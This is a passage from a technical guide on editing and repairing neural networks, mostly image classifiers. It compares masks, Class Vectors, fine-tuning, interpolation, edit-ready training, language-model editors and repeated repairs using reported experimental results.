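Most methods corrected nearly 100% of the pictures used for the repair, so they barely differed in reliability. The learned masks gave the best trade-off between generalization and locality. Yang and colleagues tested masks that allowed between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's weights to change, and found that training fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalization. They plot the results as curves without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains.

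T-Patcher, KE, MEND and ROME changed blocks at the end of the network, so the choice of layers may explain part of the ranking. The search that picked blocks 8 to 10 for the learned masks also used pictures from the same benchmark. Comparing learned masks with random masks avoids this problem because both apply to the same layers. Random masks fell clearly behind only when less than 1.65% of the model's weights could change. With larger masks, much of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights.

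The masks depended on the kind of failure. When each mask freed only 5% of the rows and columns, masks for two pictures from the same group overlapped substantially, and much more than masks for pictures from different groups. Averaging the masks from two or three pictures of the same group improved the repair. An engineer with several exemplars can therefore use them to choose which weights to train, as well as to train those weights.

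A very small mask can also prevent the repair from working. In the liver fibrosis test described earlier, the same method preserved accuracy but fixed only one of eight errors. The engineer should lower the threshold if the original picture is still misclassified after training.

### Class Vectors

Kim and Do specify the repair through features, before any weight changes. A Class Vector is the average change that training makes to the features of one class:

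κ_c = mean of *f*_new(*s*) − mean of *f*_old(*s*)

Both averages are over pictures *s* of class *c*. The functions *f*_old and *f*_new return the final features, just before the logits, from the network before and after training. To make a network forget a class, for example, Kim and Do add −1.5κ_c to its features, which more than reverses the change.

For the snow repair, they compute one vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from ordinary pictures of it, then combine them:

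*z* = λ(κ_snowy − κ_ordinary)

With λ = −1, adding *z* to the features should remove the effect of snow. The "old" network here has untrained weights. If it gives snowy and ordinary pictures nearly the same average features, *z* is roughly the trained network's average features for ordinary pictures minus its average features for snowy ones. Suppose those averages are (5, 1) for ordinary buses and (4, 3) for snowy ones. Then *z* is about (1, −2), and adding it moves a typical snowy bus's features to about (5, 1). The one-layer edit makes a similar correction, *v*∗ − *Wk*∗, but at single locations in an earlier layer.

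The engineer can apply *z* in two ways. The first leaves the weights unchanged and adds *z* whenever a picture's features are similar enough to the average for the class being repaired. The second trains a small share of the network's weights until pictures of that class produce the shifted features. For snow, Kim and Do trained 4.7 million weights in the last block of a ViT-B/32, which took 1.2 seconds.

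On the snow photographs, adding *z* without changing any weights gave average accuracies of 69.7% to 72.2% on three sizes of CLIP, up to seven points below the trained version. The direction of the shift matters, since a random vector of the same length, built into the weights, lowered accuracy to between 16.2% and 49.7%, well below that of the unrepaired networks.

Class Vectors also raised accuracy on objects with written labels, from 38.9–76.7% to 93.3–99.0% depending on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than Class Vectors on the largest model (98.8% against 93.3%) but lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 76.7% to 66.7%. The 90 test pictures were rotated, cropped and recolored versions of a few photographs. A model could be trained on one version of a photograph and tested on another, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method works on new objects.

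#### Effects on unrelated classes

Kim and Do argue that a Class Vector should hardly affect other classes. Late in training, the features of each class often cluster tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly. When this happens and some further conditions hold, the vector for one class is nearly perpendicular to the average features of every other class. With *k* classes, the cosine between them has a magnitude of about 1/(*k* − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes.

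This argument doesn't cover a shared concept well. The snow vector is the difference between two versions of a class, and snow can shift the features of many classes in the same direction. Even for a true Class Vector, the result concerns directions among the features, but training produces the new features by changing weights that also process pictures of other classes.

Kim and Do did not report how their snow and text repairs affected other ImageNet classes, but they did measure effects on other classes in their forgetting tests. The table shows each network's accuracy (%) on the classes it was supposed to keep, averaged over five choices of the class to forget.

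| Dataset | ViT-B/16 before | Features shifted | Weights changed | ViT-B/32 before | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Satellite images | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 92.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.2 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Aerial scenes | 96.8 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 96.1 | 65.4 |
| Textures | 82.3 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 79.6 | 66.3 |

Shifting the features did little damage on the ViT-B/16, but building the shift into the weights lowered accuracy by up to nine points. On the ViT-B/32, accuracy on aerial scenes fell by 31 points. Ordinary retraining kept more of that accuracy (71.8%) but removed less of the unwanted class.

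These tests trained only the roughly 1,500 weights of a layer that rescales and shifts the features. Each of those weights affects every picture, whatever its class, so restricting the number of weights doesn't guarantee locality. An engineer also has to consider how many different inputs they affect.

The choice of loss and learning rate also affected accuracy. Replacing the squared error with a KL loss raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy on the remaining aerial scenes from 90.7% to 94.5%, and on textures from 72.9% to 79.3%. Too high a learning rate reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 60.3%.

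Changing the weights was sometimes safer than shifting features. On a ResNet-50 that classified digits, shifting features reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 84.2%, while changing the weights left it at 99.1%.

### Was fine-tuning a weak baseline?

Researchers who propose an editing method usually compare it with fine-tuning, so a badly run baseline makes the new method look better. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* identifies this problem in studies that edit facts in language models. The baselines in these studies typically trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set repeatedly and averages the gradients of several examples at each step.

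Training on one fact at a time lets later edits overwrite earlier ones. After training on 1,000 facts this way, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly for 96% of the last 200 but only 51% of the first 200. With five passes through the whole set, the model learned 97% to 99% of the facts in every part.

The next table shows how this one correction affects a common fine-tuning method, still with one example per step. Each cell gives the result before and after the correction, in percent. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, and the last column gives the unedited model's score on them.

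| Model | Facts learned | Correct when reworded | General ability | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

The correction nearly solved the problem of learning the facts but left the models much worse at other tasks. Using larger batches, so that each step averages over several facts, recovered much of the lost ability. The researchers then tuned each layer and several of its parts separately, and found that a single matrix in a later feed-forward layer was usually a good choice. Tuning only that matrix also trains selected weights, but the selection is the same for every edit.

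With all three changes, fine-tuning taught the Llama model 99.0% of 3,000 facts and left its general ability almost unchanged, at 57.0%. Two methods derived from ROME did worse. AlphaEdit taught it 64.5% of the facts and lowered its general ability to 54.7%, while MEMIT taught it 26.2% and lowered its general ability to 25.7%. But MEMIT did better than fine-tuning on a second dataset, which put irrelevant text before each question. The edited Llama model answered 48.5% of those questions correctly after MEMIT and 33.2% after fine-tuning.

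Only part of this evidence applies to the 2021 comparison, because it all comes from language models and thousands of edits. Santurkar and colleagues repaired one concept at a time, so no later repair could overwrite an earlier one. Larger batches would not have helped much, because all the exemplars had the same label. The evidence applies more directly to an engineer with several failures to repair, who should train on them together so that later repairs don't overwrite earlier ones. One-layer edits have the same problem, since the fossil network described earlier largely lost each edit when it received the next.

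Like overall accuracy, general ability is a coarse test of side effects, because a model could keep its score while giving new wrong answers about facts related to the edited ones.

### Fine-tuning and editing in medical systems

In July 2026, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* compared fine-tuning with LoRA against three editing methods, MEND, GRACE and BalancEdit, on vision-language models, which are much larger networks that answer questions about pictures. GRACE and BalancEdit keep the original weights and store changed versions of one layer. They use a stored version only when the features of a new input fall within a set distance of those from an earlier correction. None of the methods is a rank-one edit computed with *C*.

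The benchmark has 16,276 questions about 1,398 medical images. The table compares LoRA with BalancEdit, the strongest of the three editing methods, after one correction and after a series. The figures are percentages, averaged over four medical models with 2 to 34 billion parameters.

| Measure | LoRA, one | LoRA, series | BalancEdit, one | BalancEdit, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the original error | 99 | 87 | 99 | 66 |
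| Corrects it on other images with the same finding | 95 | 89 | 77 | 56 |
| Corrects it when other findings are also present | 40 | 48 | 22 | 25 |
| Keeps correct answers to the same question on unrelated images | 58 | 59 | 63 | 42 |
| Keeps correct answers to different questions about the same condition | 77 | 8 | 88 | 67 |
| Overall score | 50 | 31 | 36 | 42 |

After a single correction, LoRA had the better overall score on all four models. It generalized more widely, and its locality was only moderately worse. After a series of corrections, it still generalized better, but the models lost 92% of their previously correct answers to different questions about the same condition.

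The overall score is a harmonic mean of ten measures, so one very low value lowers it sharply. On LLaVA-Med, one of the four models, LoRA scored 0.21 after a series of corrections and BalancEdit scored 0.46. Without the measure on which LoRA scored very low, LoRA would have 0.58 and BalancEdit 0.45. BalancEdit's lead on this model therefore depends on a single kind of side effect, although one that a hospital could hardly ignore.

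Every experiment used a batch size of one, one of the flaws found in the language-model studies, and this may also have hurt LoRA's results. Larger batches might have preserved more correct answers, but they may not have closed the gap, since in the language models they helped a LoRA-based method much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers traced the difference in locality to the models' features. They corrected errors only on brain and lung images, then measured the average features for four body parts. LoRA also moved the averages for the abdomen and heart, while BalancEdit moved almost only those for the brain and lungs. The features were already similar before editing, with an average cosine of about 0.8 between pairs. If a layer's keys were equally similar and of equal length, a rank-one edit without *C* would shift the output for a typical unrelated key by 80% of the intended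 change. Using *C* should reduce this shift, but the researchers did not test such an edit.

BalancEdit's restriction also has drawbacks. After a correction that enabled one model to recognise a single brain lesion, the model failed on an image that also contained a second lesion. In another case, a correction for a patient's first scan also affected the model's output on a healthy scan from three months later, causing it to detect a disease that was no longer there.

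The researchers also combined the two methods by storing small LoRA updates and activating each only for similar inputs. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the best version scored 0.49 overall, compared with 0.39 for BalancEdit and 0.30 for LoRA after a series of corrections. It kept 83% of the correct answers to different questions about the same condition, while LoRA alone kept 7%. This version changed only the later language layers and the component that passes image features to them. Also changing the vision encoder brought no consistent gain. However, the benchmark includes errors of any origin, so these results don't show where to repair an error that starts with one misread visual concept.

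## Finding and limiting side effects

A repair can damage the network without changing any of its predicted labels on the ordinary test images. Suppose the "school bus" logit leads its closest rival by 2.0 on a clear photograph, and a repair cuts that lead to 0.5. The predicted label is still correct, but if blur reduces the lead by 1.0, the repaired network will misclassify a blurred copy that the original got right.

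An ordinary test set resembles the training data, so it contains few blurred pictures, dark pictures or sketches. The engineer can also test on pictures like these, of classes without the concept, to find damage that the ordinary test set may miss. Researchers call this kind of difference from the training data a distribution shift, and they call a network robust if its accuracy holds up under one.

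### Robustness after an edit

Brown and colleagues ran such tests on edited and fine-tuned versions of VGG16, a vision transformer and CLIP. They examined the robustness of both the network in general and the repaired behaviour. Edits tended to make the networks less robust in general, by an amount that depended on the editing method and the layer. The paper shows the size of these losses only in charts.

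The 0.25-point limit in the 2021 comparison applied only to ordinary test images, so the loss on blurred or unusual ones could have been larger.

Sinitsin and colleagues measured how much the choice of method and layer can matter, though only on ordinary images. They used gradient steps to change the label that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave to one picture. They did this 1,000 times, each time from the same starting weights. The table shows the average change in the test error rate, in percentage points. RMSProp is a form of gradient descent that takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large.

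| Part of the network changed | Plain gradient descent | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| First chain of blocks | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Second chain | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Third chain | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Fourth chain | 4.76 | 1.99 |

Changing the first chain did by far the most damage, which fits the earlier finding that repairs in early layers disturb many classes. Even with the best choice of layers, Adam caused a drop of 19.4 points, compared with 1.77 for RMSProp. Sinitsin and colleagues think Adam's momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, works badly when an edit takes only three or four steps. The 2021 edit also used Adam, but for thousands of steps and in a single permitted direction, so this result may not apply to it. The random labels also make the test harsher than a real repair.

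### Weight interpolation

An engineer who finds side effects can apply only part of the repair. Weight interpolation mixes the weights from before and after it:

*W*(α) = (1 − α)*W*_old + α*W*_new

The formula is equivalent to *W*_old + αΔ*W*, so α = 0 gives the original network, α = 0.6 applies 60% of the weight change, and α = 1 applies the full repair.

A partial repair can be better than a full one because each picture's label changes only when α, the fraction of the repair applied, passes a certain value, and that value differs between pictures. Suppose "snowplow" leads "school bus" by 1.0 on a picture of a snowy bus, and the full repair raises "school bus" by 2.0 relative to "snowplow". The label becomes correct once α passes 0.5. On an indoor picture, "teapot" leads by 0.6 and the full repair reduces that lead by 0.75, so the label becomes wrong once α passes 0.8. Any value between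 0.5 and 0.8 corrects the bus's label and keeps the teapot's label correct. If the teapot's label changed at 0.4 instead, no value of α would do both.

This arithmetic is exact if the repair changed only the final layer. For a convolution, the layer's output before the ReLU still changes in proportion to α, but the later layers can bend the effect. After global fine-tuning the changes also multiply each other, since two successive linear layers give

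(*W*_2 + αΔ*W*_2)(*W*_1 + αΔ*W*_1)

which contains a term in α². Brown and colleagues proposed a one-layer version, 1-layer interpolation, to manage the trade-off between the repair and general robustness. It changes one layer and interpolates only that layer's weights.

The best evidence for interpolation comes from much larger repairs. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on nine tasks it did badly on, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits, then interpolated using PAINT, the method mentioned earlier as a defence against written labels. On a ViT-L/14, accuracy on the nine tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. Smaller learning rates, early stopping and a penalty on moving the weights gave the same trade-offs, but each needs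 a new training run for every setting, whereas interpolation lets the engineer test any number of α values after a single run.

When Ilharco and colleagues trained on half the classes of a satellite dataset, accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. Mai and colleagues found that classes absent from the training data usually lost accuracy after fine-tuning. One difference is that Ilharco and colleagues kept CLIP's final layer fixed and interpolated between the old and new weights, moving only part of the way to the new ones. They also trained for 2,000 steps of 128 pictures each, so their result is weak evidence about a repair from three exemplars. Interpolation worked less well on ResNets than on vision transformers of similar size, and better on larger models.

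#### Choosing α from a curve

To choose α, the engineer computes the mixed weights at several values of α and tests each resulting network on validation images. The accuracy figures below, in percent, are invented. The snowy pictures come from other classes in which the concept appears.

| α | 100 snowy pictures | 50,000 ordinary pictures | Blurred copies of the ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
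| 0 | 40 | 73.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 73.7 | 49.9 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 73.6 | 49.5 |
| 0.6 | 61 | 73.5 | 48.6 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 73.0 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 63 | 71.9 | 43.0 |

The full repair is worse than α = 0.8 in every column, so the engineer can discard it. The choice among the other values depends on the selection rule. Ilharco and colleagues usually picked the value with the highest average accuracy across the new and old tasks. Here that value is 0.8, which averages 68.5 on the snowy and ordinary pictures. But moving from 0.6 to 0.8 corrects only three more snowy pictures and adds a net 250 errors on ordinary ones. The average obscures this tradeoff because it gives the two sets equal weight, and the net score can obscure it for the same reason.

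With the 0.25-point limit from 2021, the engineer would choose α = 0.6, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on ordinary pictures but by 1.4 points on the blurred copies. If the engineer also limits the loss on blurred copies to one point, the choice is α = 0.4, which keeps 15 of the 23 points that the full repair gained on snow.

The curve can also help compare two repairs. Each has its own best α, so comparing them at full strength may favour the one that happened to have milder settings.

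### Language models as editors

In their November 2026 study, Ropinski and Kranz left it to the editor itself to limit damage. The language models received no images. They could use tools to run the network on the supplied pictures, inspect its predictions and features, and read and change some of its weights. Each process allowed 20 runs, 30 readings and eight edits. Each request was to move a concept to another class, stop the network from confusing one class with another, or correct misclassified sketches of one class.

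The two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, changed the final layer in 587 of 600 processes. This doesn't show that the final layer is the best place for a repair, because the tools and limits favored it. One tool listed how much each final feature contributed to the score of one class over another, which points an editor towards that layer. One edit could change at most 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the whole final layer. The last convolution of a ResNet-18 has 36 times as many weights, so eight edits were too few to change all of it, as an edit of the 2021 kind would.

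The first edit achieved most of the final net score (success minus side effect) but also did the most damage, lowering overall test accuracy by about 10 points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered much of that accuracy, leaving the final loss of 3 to 4 points mentioned earlier. Opus produced some clearly worse versions along the way. Astra gave up some success for fewer side effects, and its net score on networks with standard training fell from 0.69 to 0.63.

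The damage also depended on the type of edit. On networks with standard training, Opus lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.0 points when it fixed a confusion between two classes, but by 3.4 to 4.1 points when it corrected sketches. Moving a concept to another class lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 5.1 points. A small part of that last loss is intended, because the accuracy test used the original labels and counted every successfully moved picture as an error.

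Weaker language models did more harm to the networks they edited. Gemma-4-26B lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 18 points, and the drop grew as it made more edits.

The study didn't compare editing with fine-tuning. Its rules barred gradients, training and added layers so that every editor had to change weights directly. The results therefore can't show whether fine-tuning on the same few pictures would have corrected more errors or caused fewer new ones.

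### Preparing a network for later repairs

The methods so far take the trained network as it is. An engineer who expects to repair a network later can also train it so that repairs do less damage. *Editable Neural Networks*, the 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, does this by rehearsing edits during training:

1. Take a picture and a new label for it, chosen at random.
2. Make up to ten gradient steps on a copy of the network, until the copy gives the new label.
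3. Compare the copy's predictions on other pictures with those of the network before the edit.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same edit would succeed sooner and disturb less, then discard the copy.

The network learns to minimise

*L* = *L*_base + *c*_edit *L*_edit + *c*_loc *L*_loc

*L*_base is the usual training loss. *L*_edit is zero if the rehearsed edit succeeded, and otherwise is the gap between the new label's log-probability and the highest log-probability of any label. *L*_loc is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. The constants *c*_edit and *c*_loc set how much *L*_edit and *L*_loc count. Because each gradient step is differentiable, the effect of the original weights on the edited copy can be calculated during training.

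On CIFAR-10, the average damage from an edit fell from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points, while the unedited network's error rate rose only from 6.3% to 6.31%. Raising *c*_loc tenfold cut the damage to 0.65 points but raised the error rate to 7.19%. Training took about 2.5 times as long.

The results on ImageNet were less simple. The table shows the average change in the error rate after an edit, in percentage points. The second row is for a network trained further to match the original network's predictions, without rehearsing edits.

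| Preparation | Part changed by the edit | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Third chain of blocks | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| Further training, no rehearsal | Added layer | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| Rehearsed edits | Third chain of blocks | 3.78 | 4.47 |
| Rehearsed edits | Added layer | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Rehearsal hardly helped when the edits changed existing layers of the ResNet-18. The large improvement required a new layer after the last convolution, trained for the purpose, so an engineer who can't alter the architecture can expect much less. The tests also measured damage and success on single pictures with random labels, so they don't show that, in a prepared network, a repair for police vans in snow would also work for buses in snow.

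#### Rehearsing direct edits

Ropinski and Kranz adapted the idea to the edits that language models make. Their Edit-Ready Training replaces the gradient steps with a formula for changing the final layer:

*W*′ = *W* + β(*e*_t − *e*_y)*d*ᵀ

Here *y* is the class the model now assigns to the pictures and *t* is the class it should assign. The vectors *e*_t and *e*_y pick out the rows of *W* for these classes, so the edit adds β*d* to row *t* and subtracts it from row *y*. In the simpler of two versions, *d* is one for the eight features that most distinguish the pictures to be changed from the reference pictures, and zero for all other features. The number β is just large enough for *t* to win by an average of one logit.

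Suppose only one feature is selected, its average is 3 in the pictures to be changed, and the old class leads by 2. The lead has to move by 3 to put the new class ahead by 1. Each unit of β moves it by 2 × 3 = 6, so β is 0.5. In a reference picture where the same feature is 1, the lead moves by 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which may be enough to change the label. If the feature were 0, the lead would not move. Training penalises changed predictions on the reference pictures and failures on new pictures of the concept, so it favours networks that give each concept features that few other pictures share.

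Ropinski and Kranz compared this with standard training, with a version of Editable Neural Networks that took trial gradient steps on the final layer during training, and with label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 80% instead of 100%, so that smaller changes can alter a label. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset, task and network. Those in the last three columns were calculated from the study's results for each combination.

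| Training | Net score, Astra | Net score, Opus | Success, Opus | Side effect, Opus | Accuracy lost, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.043 | 2.7 points |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.057 | 3.5 points |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.054 | 3.8 points |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.057 | 3.9 points |

Preparation raised the net score because more edits succeeded, but it didn't reduce the damage. With Opus, side effects and accuracy loss were both somewhat larger on prepared networks. In these tests, preparation had no benefit for an engineer mainly concerned with the classes without the concept.

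The gains also varied widely across combinations. For fixing confusions on Entity-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Edit-Ready Training raised Astra's net score from 0.46 to 0.79 and Opus's from 0.44 to 0.74. On Waterbirds with a vision transformer, Astra's score rose from 0.50 to 0.74 and Opus's from 0.33 to 0.76. But in four of the nine combinations, the standard network was already easy to edit, and this preparation added little on average. Two of the four moved concepts between classes on CIFAR-100 (small pictures, here in 20 broad classes), and the other two corrected sketches.

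Edit-Ready Training's lead over Editable Neural Networks was 0.03 for Astra and 0.04 for Opus, small enough to be chance. Preparation can also change a network's accuracy before anyone edits it. The vision transformer for the sketch task was 85% accurate after Edit-Ready Training, compared with 90% after standard training, while the Waterbirds networks became 4 to 6 points more accurate. An engineer can try a few edits on the standard version of a network before preparing it, since the gains from preparation were largest where those edits did badly.

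### Repeated repairs

A network in use may need many repairs, and each starts from weights that the earlier ones have changed. The matrix *C* in a one-layer edit protects the keys of ordinary pictures, but it contains nothing about previous repairs. In the earlier two-feature example, *C* had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the snow key was (1, 1). Suppose the next repair is for gravel, whose key is (1, 2). The table shows how far the gravel edit shifts the output for other keys, as a share of the change it makes for gravel. The last column shows the shifts when the engineer counts the snow key 100 times in *C* to protect the first repair.

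| Key | Original *C* | Snow key added to *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (1, 1) | 53% | 8% |
| Common key (1, 0) | 6% | −85% |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 47% | 92% |

With the original *C*, the gravel edit undoes or distorts much of the snow repair. Adding the snow key to *C* prevents most of that but shifts the disturbance to ordinary pictures, because a layer with only two features has no other direction free. A real layer has hundreds of features and so more free directions, but every protected repair reduces them. If a previous repair changed an earlier layer in the network, the engineer also has to recompute *C*, because the keys that reach the later layer have changed.

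There is little evidence on long series of edits to image classifiers. Sinitsin and colleagues report that a network trained with their method could handle a sequence of edits, but they tested this only briefly. Ropinski and Kranz leave sequences of edits to future work.

The most useful measurement for classification comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who trained CLIP on the nine tasks one after another and averaged its accuracy on the new tasks with its accuracy on ImageNet. For a ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this average by 4.6 points compared with the original model, while interpolating after every task raised it by 11 points. Forgetting still occurred with interpolation, and training on all nine tasks together did better.

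Most other studies concern vision-language models, and their results differ on how many edits it takes to cause damage. In a further test on one model, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* found that results after 50 edits were often close to those after one, with clear losses by 200. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp drop by 50 edits. After 250, two methods that fine-tune the last language layer had almost no accuracy left on either of two Qwen models. A number of edits that is safe for one model and method therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

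A method that relies on the original weights can also fail as edits accumulate. MEND, for example, trains its hypernetwork on the unedited model. In *VLKEB* (2024), a benchmark for vision-language models, successive edits soon changed the weights so much that MEND collapsed. One model stopped producing valid numbers after about 14 edits, another after about 20 and a third after 50. The learned masks described earlier also come from a network trained on the original classifier, so an engineer should check whether they still work on a classifier that has already been repaired several times.

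Methods that store corrections outside the weights generally keep working through more edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that they stayed robust as edits accumulated but had trouble with pictures that looked different but meant much the same. In the cultural study, however, two such methods, GRACE and WISE, seemed stable over long series of edits mainly because they left unrelated answers unchanged, while their success on the edits themselves declined.

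### Rolling back and retesting

Before each repair, the engineer should save a complete copy of the network, including the running averages in the normalization layers, because fine-tuning can change those even when the layers' weights are frozen. The engineer should also keep the exemplars and test images for that repair, and record the chosen layer, the value of α and the results.

Restoring the last saved copy of the weights then undoes the latest repair. Removing an older repair is harder because later ones were computed with its weight change in place. Subtracting that change takes only the two stored vectors if the update was rank-one. But the gravel repair added exactly what the layer needed after the snow repair to reach the target for gravel, so subtracting the snow repair would leave the output for gravel off target. It is safer to restore the copy made before the unwanted repair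 and recompute the later ones.

*Aging with GRACE* (2022), a paper on repeated edits to language models, sets three conditions for a network after every edit: the new edit works, earlier edits still work, and the network behaves on its training data as it did before any edits. For a visual concept, the engineer should test the first two conditions on held-out pictures, including pictures of other classes that contain the concept, because the network can still classify the exemplars correctly when the repair no longer generalizes.

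The third condition compares the network with the original, not with the version before the latest repair, because small losses add up. Twenty repairs that each lose 0.25 percentage points would all pass the 2021 limit but lose five points in total. Comparing with the previous version as well shows which repair caused a loss.

Testing every earlier repair takes longer as the list grows. In a series of over 5,000 edits, *ReasonEdit* therefore tested a random sample of 50 of the edits made so far after every 200 edits. An engineer with a few dozen visual repairs can test them all, and a random sample could easily miss the one that failed.

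If an old repair no longer works, the engineer can check its saved results to see whether it ever did. The cultural study made a similar distinction by comparing the first quarter of its edits with the last. Fine-tuned models did much better on the recent edits, so they had learned the early ones and then forgotten them. WISE did about equally badly on both, which points to interference among the stored edits. If a visual repair worked at first but has since failed, the engineer can protect it by lowering α for the later repair that displaced it or, if all the exemplars are still available, by returning to the original network and fitting the repairs together.
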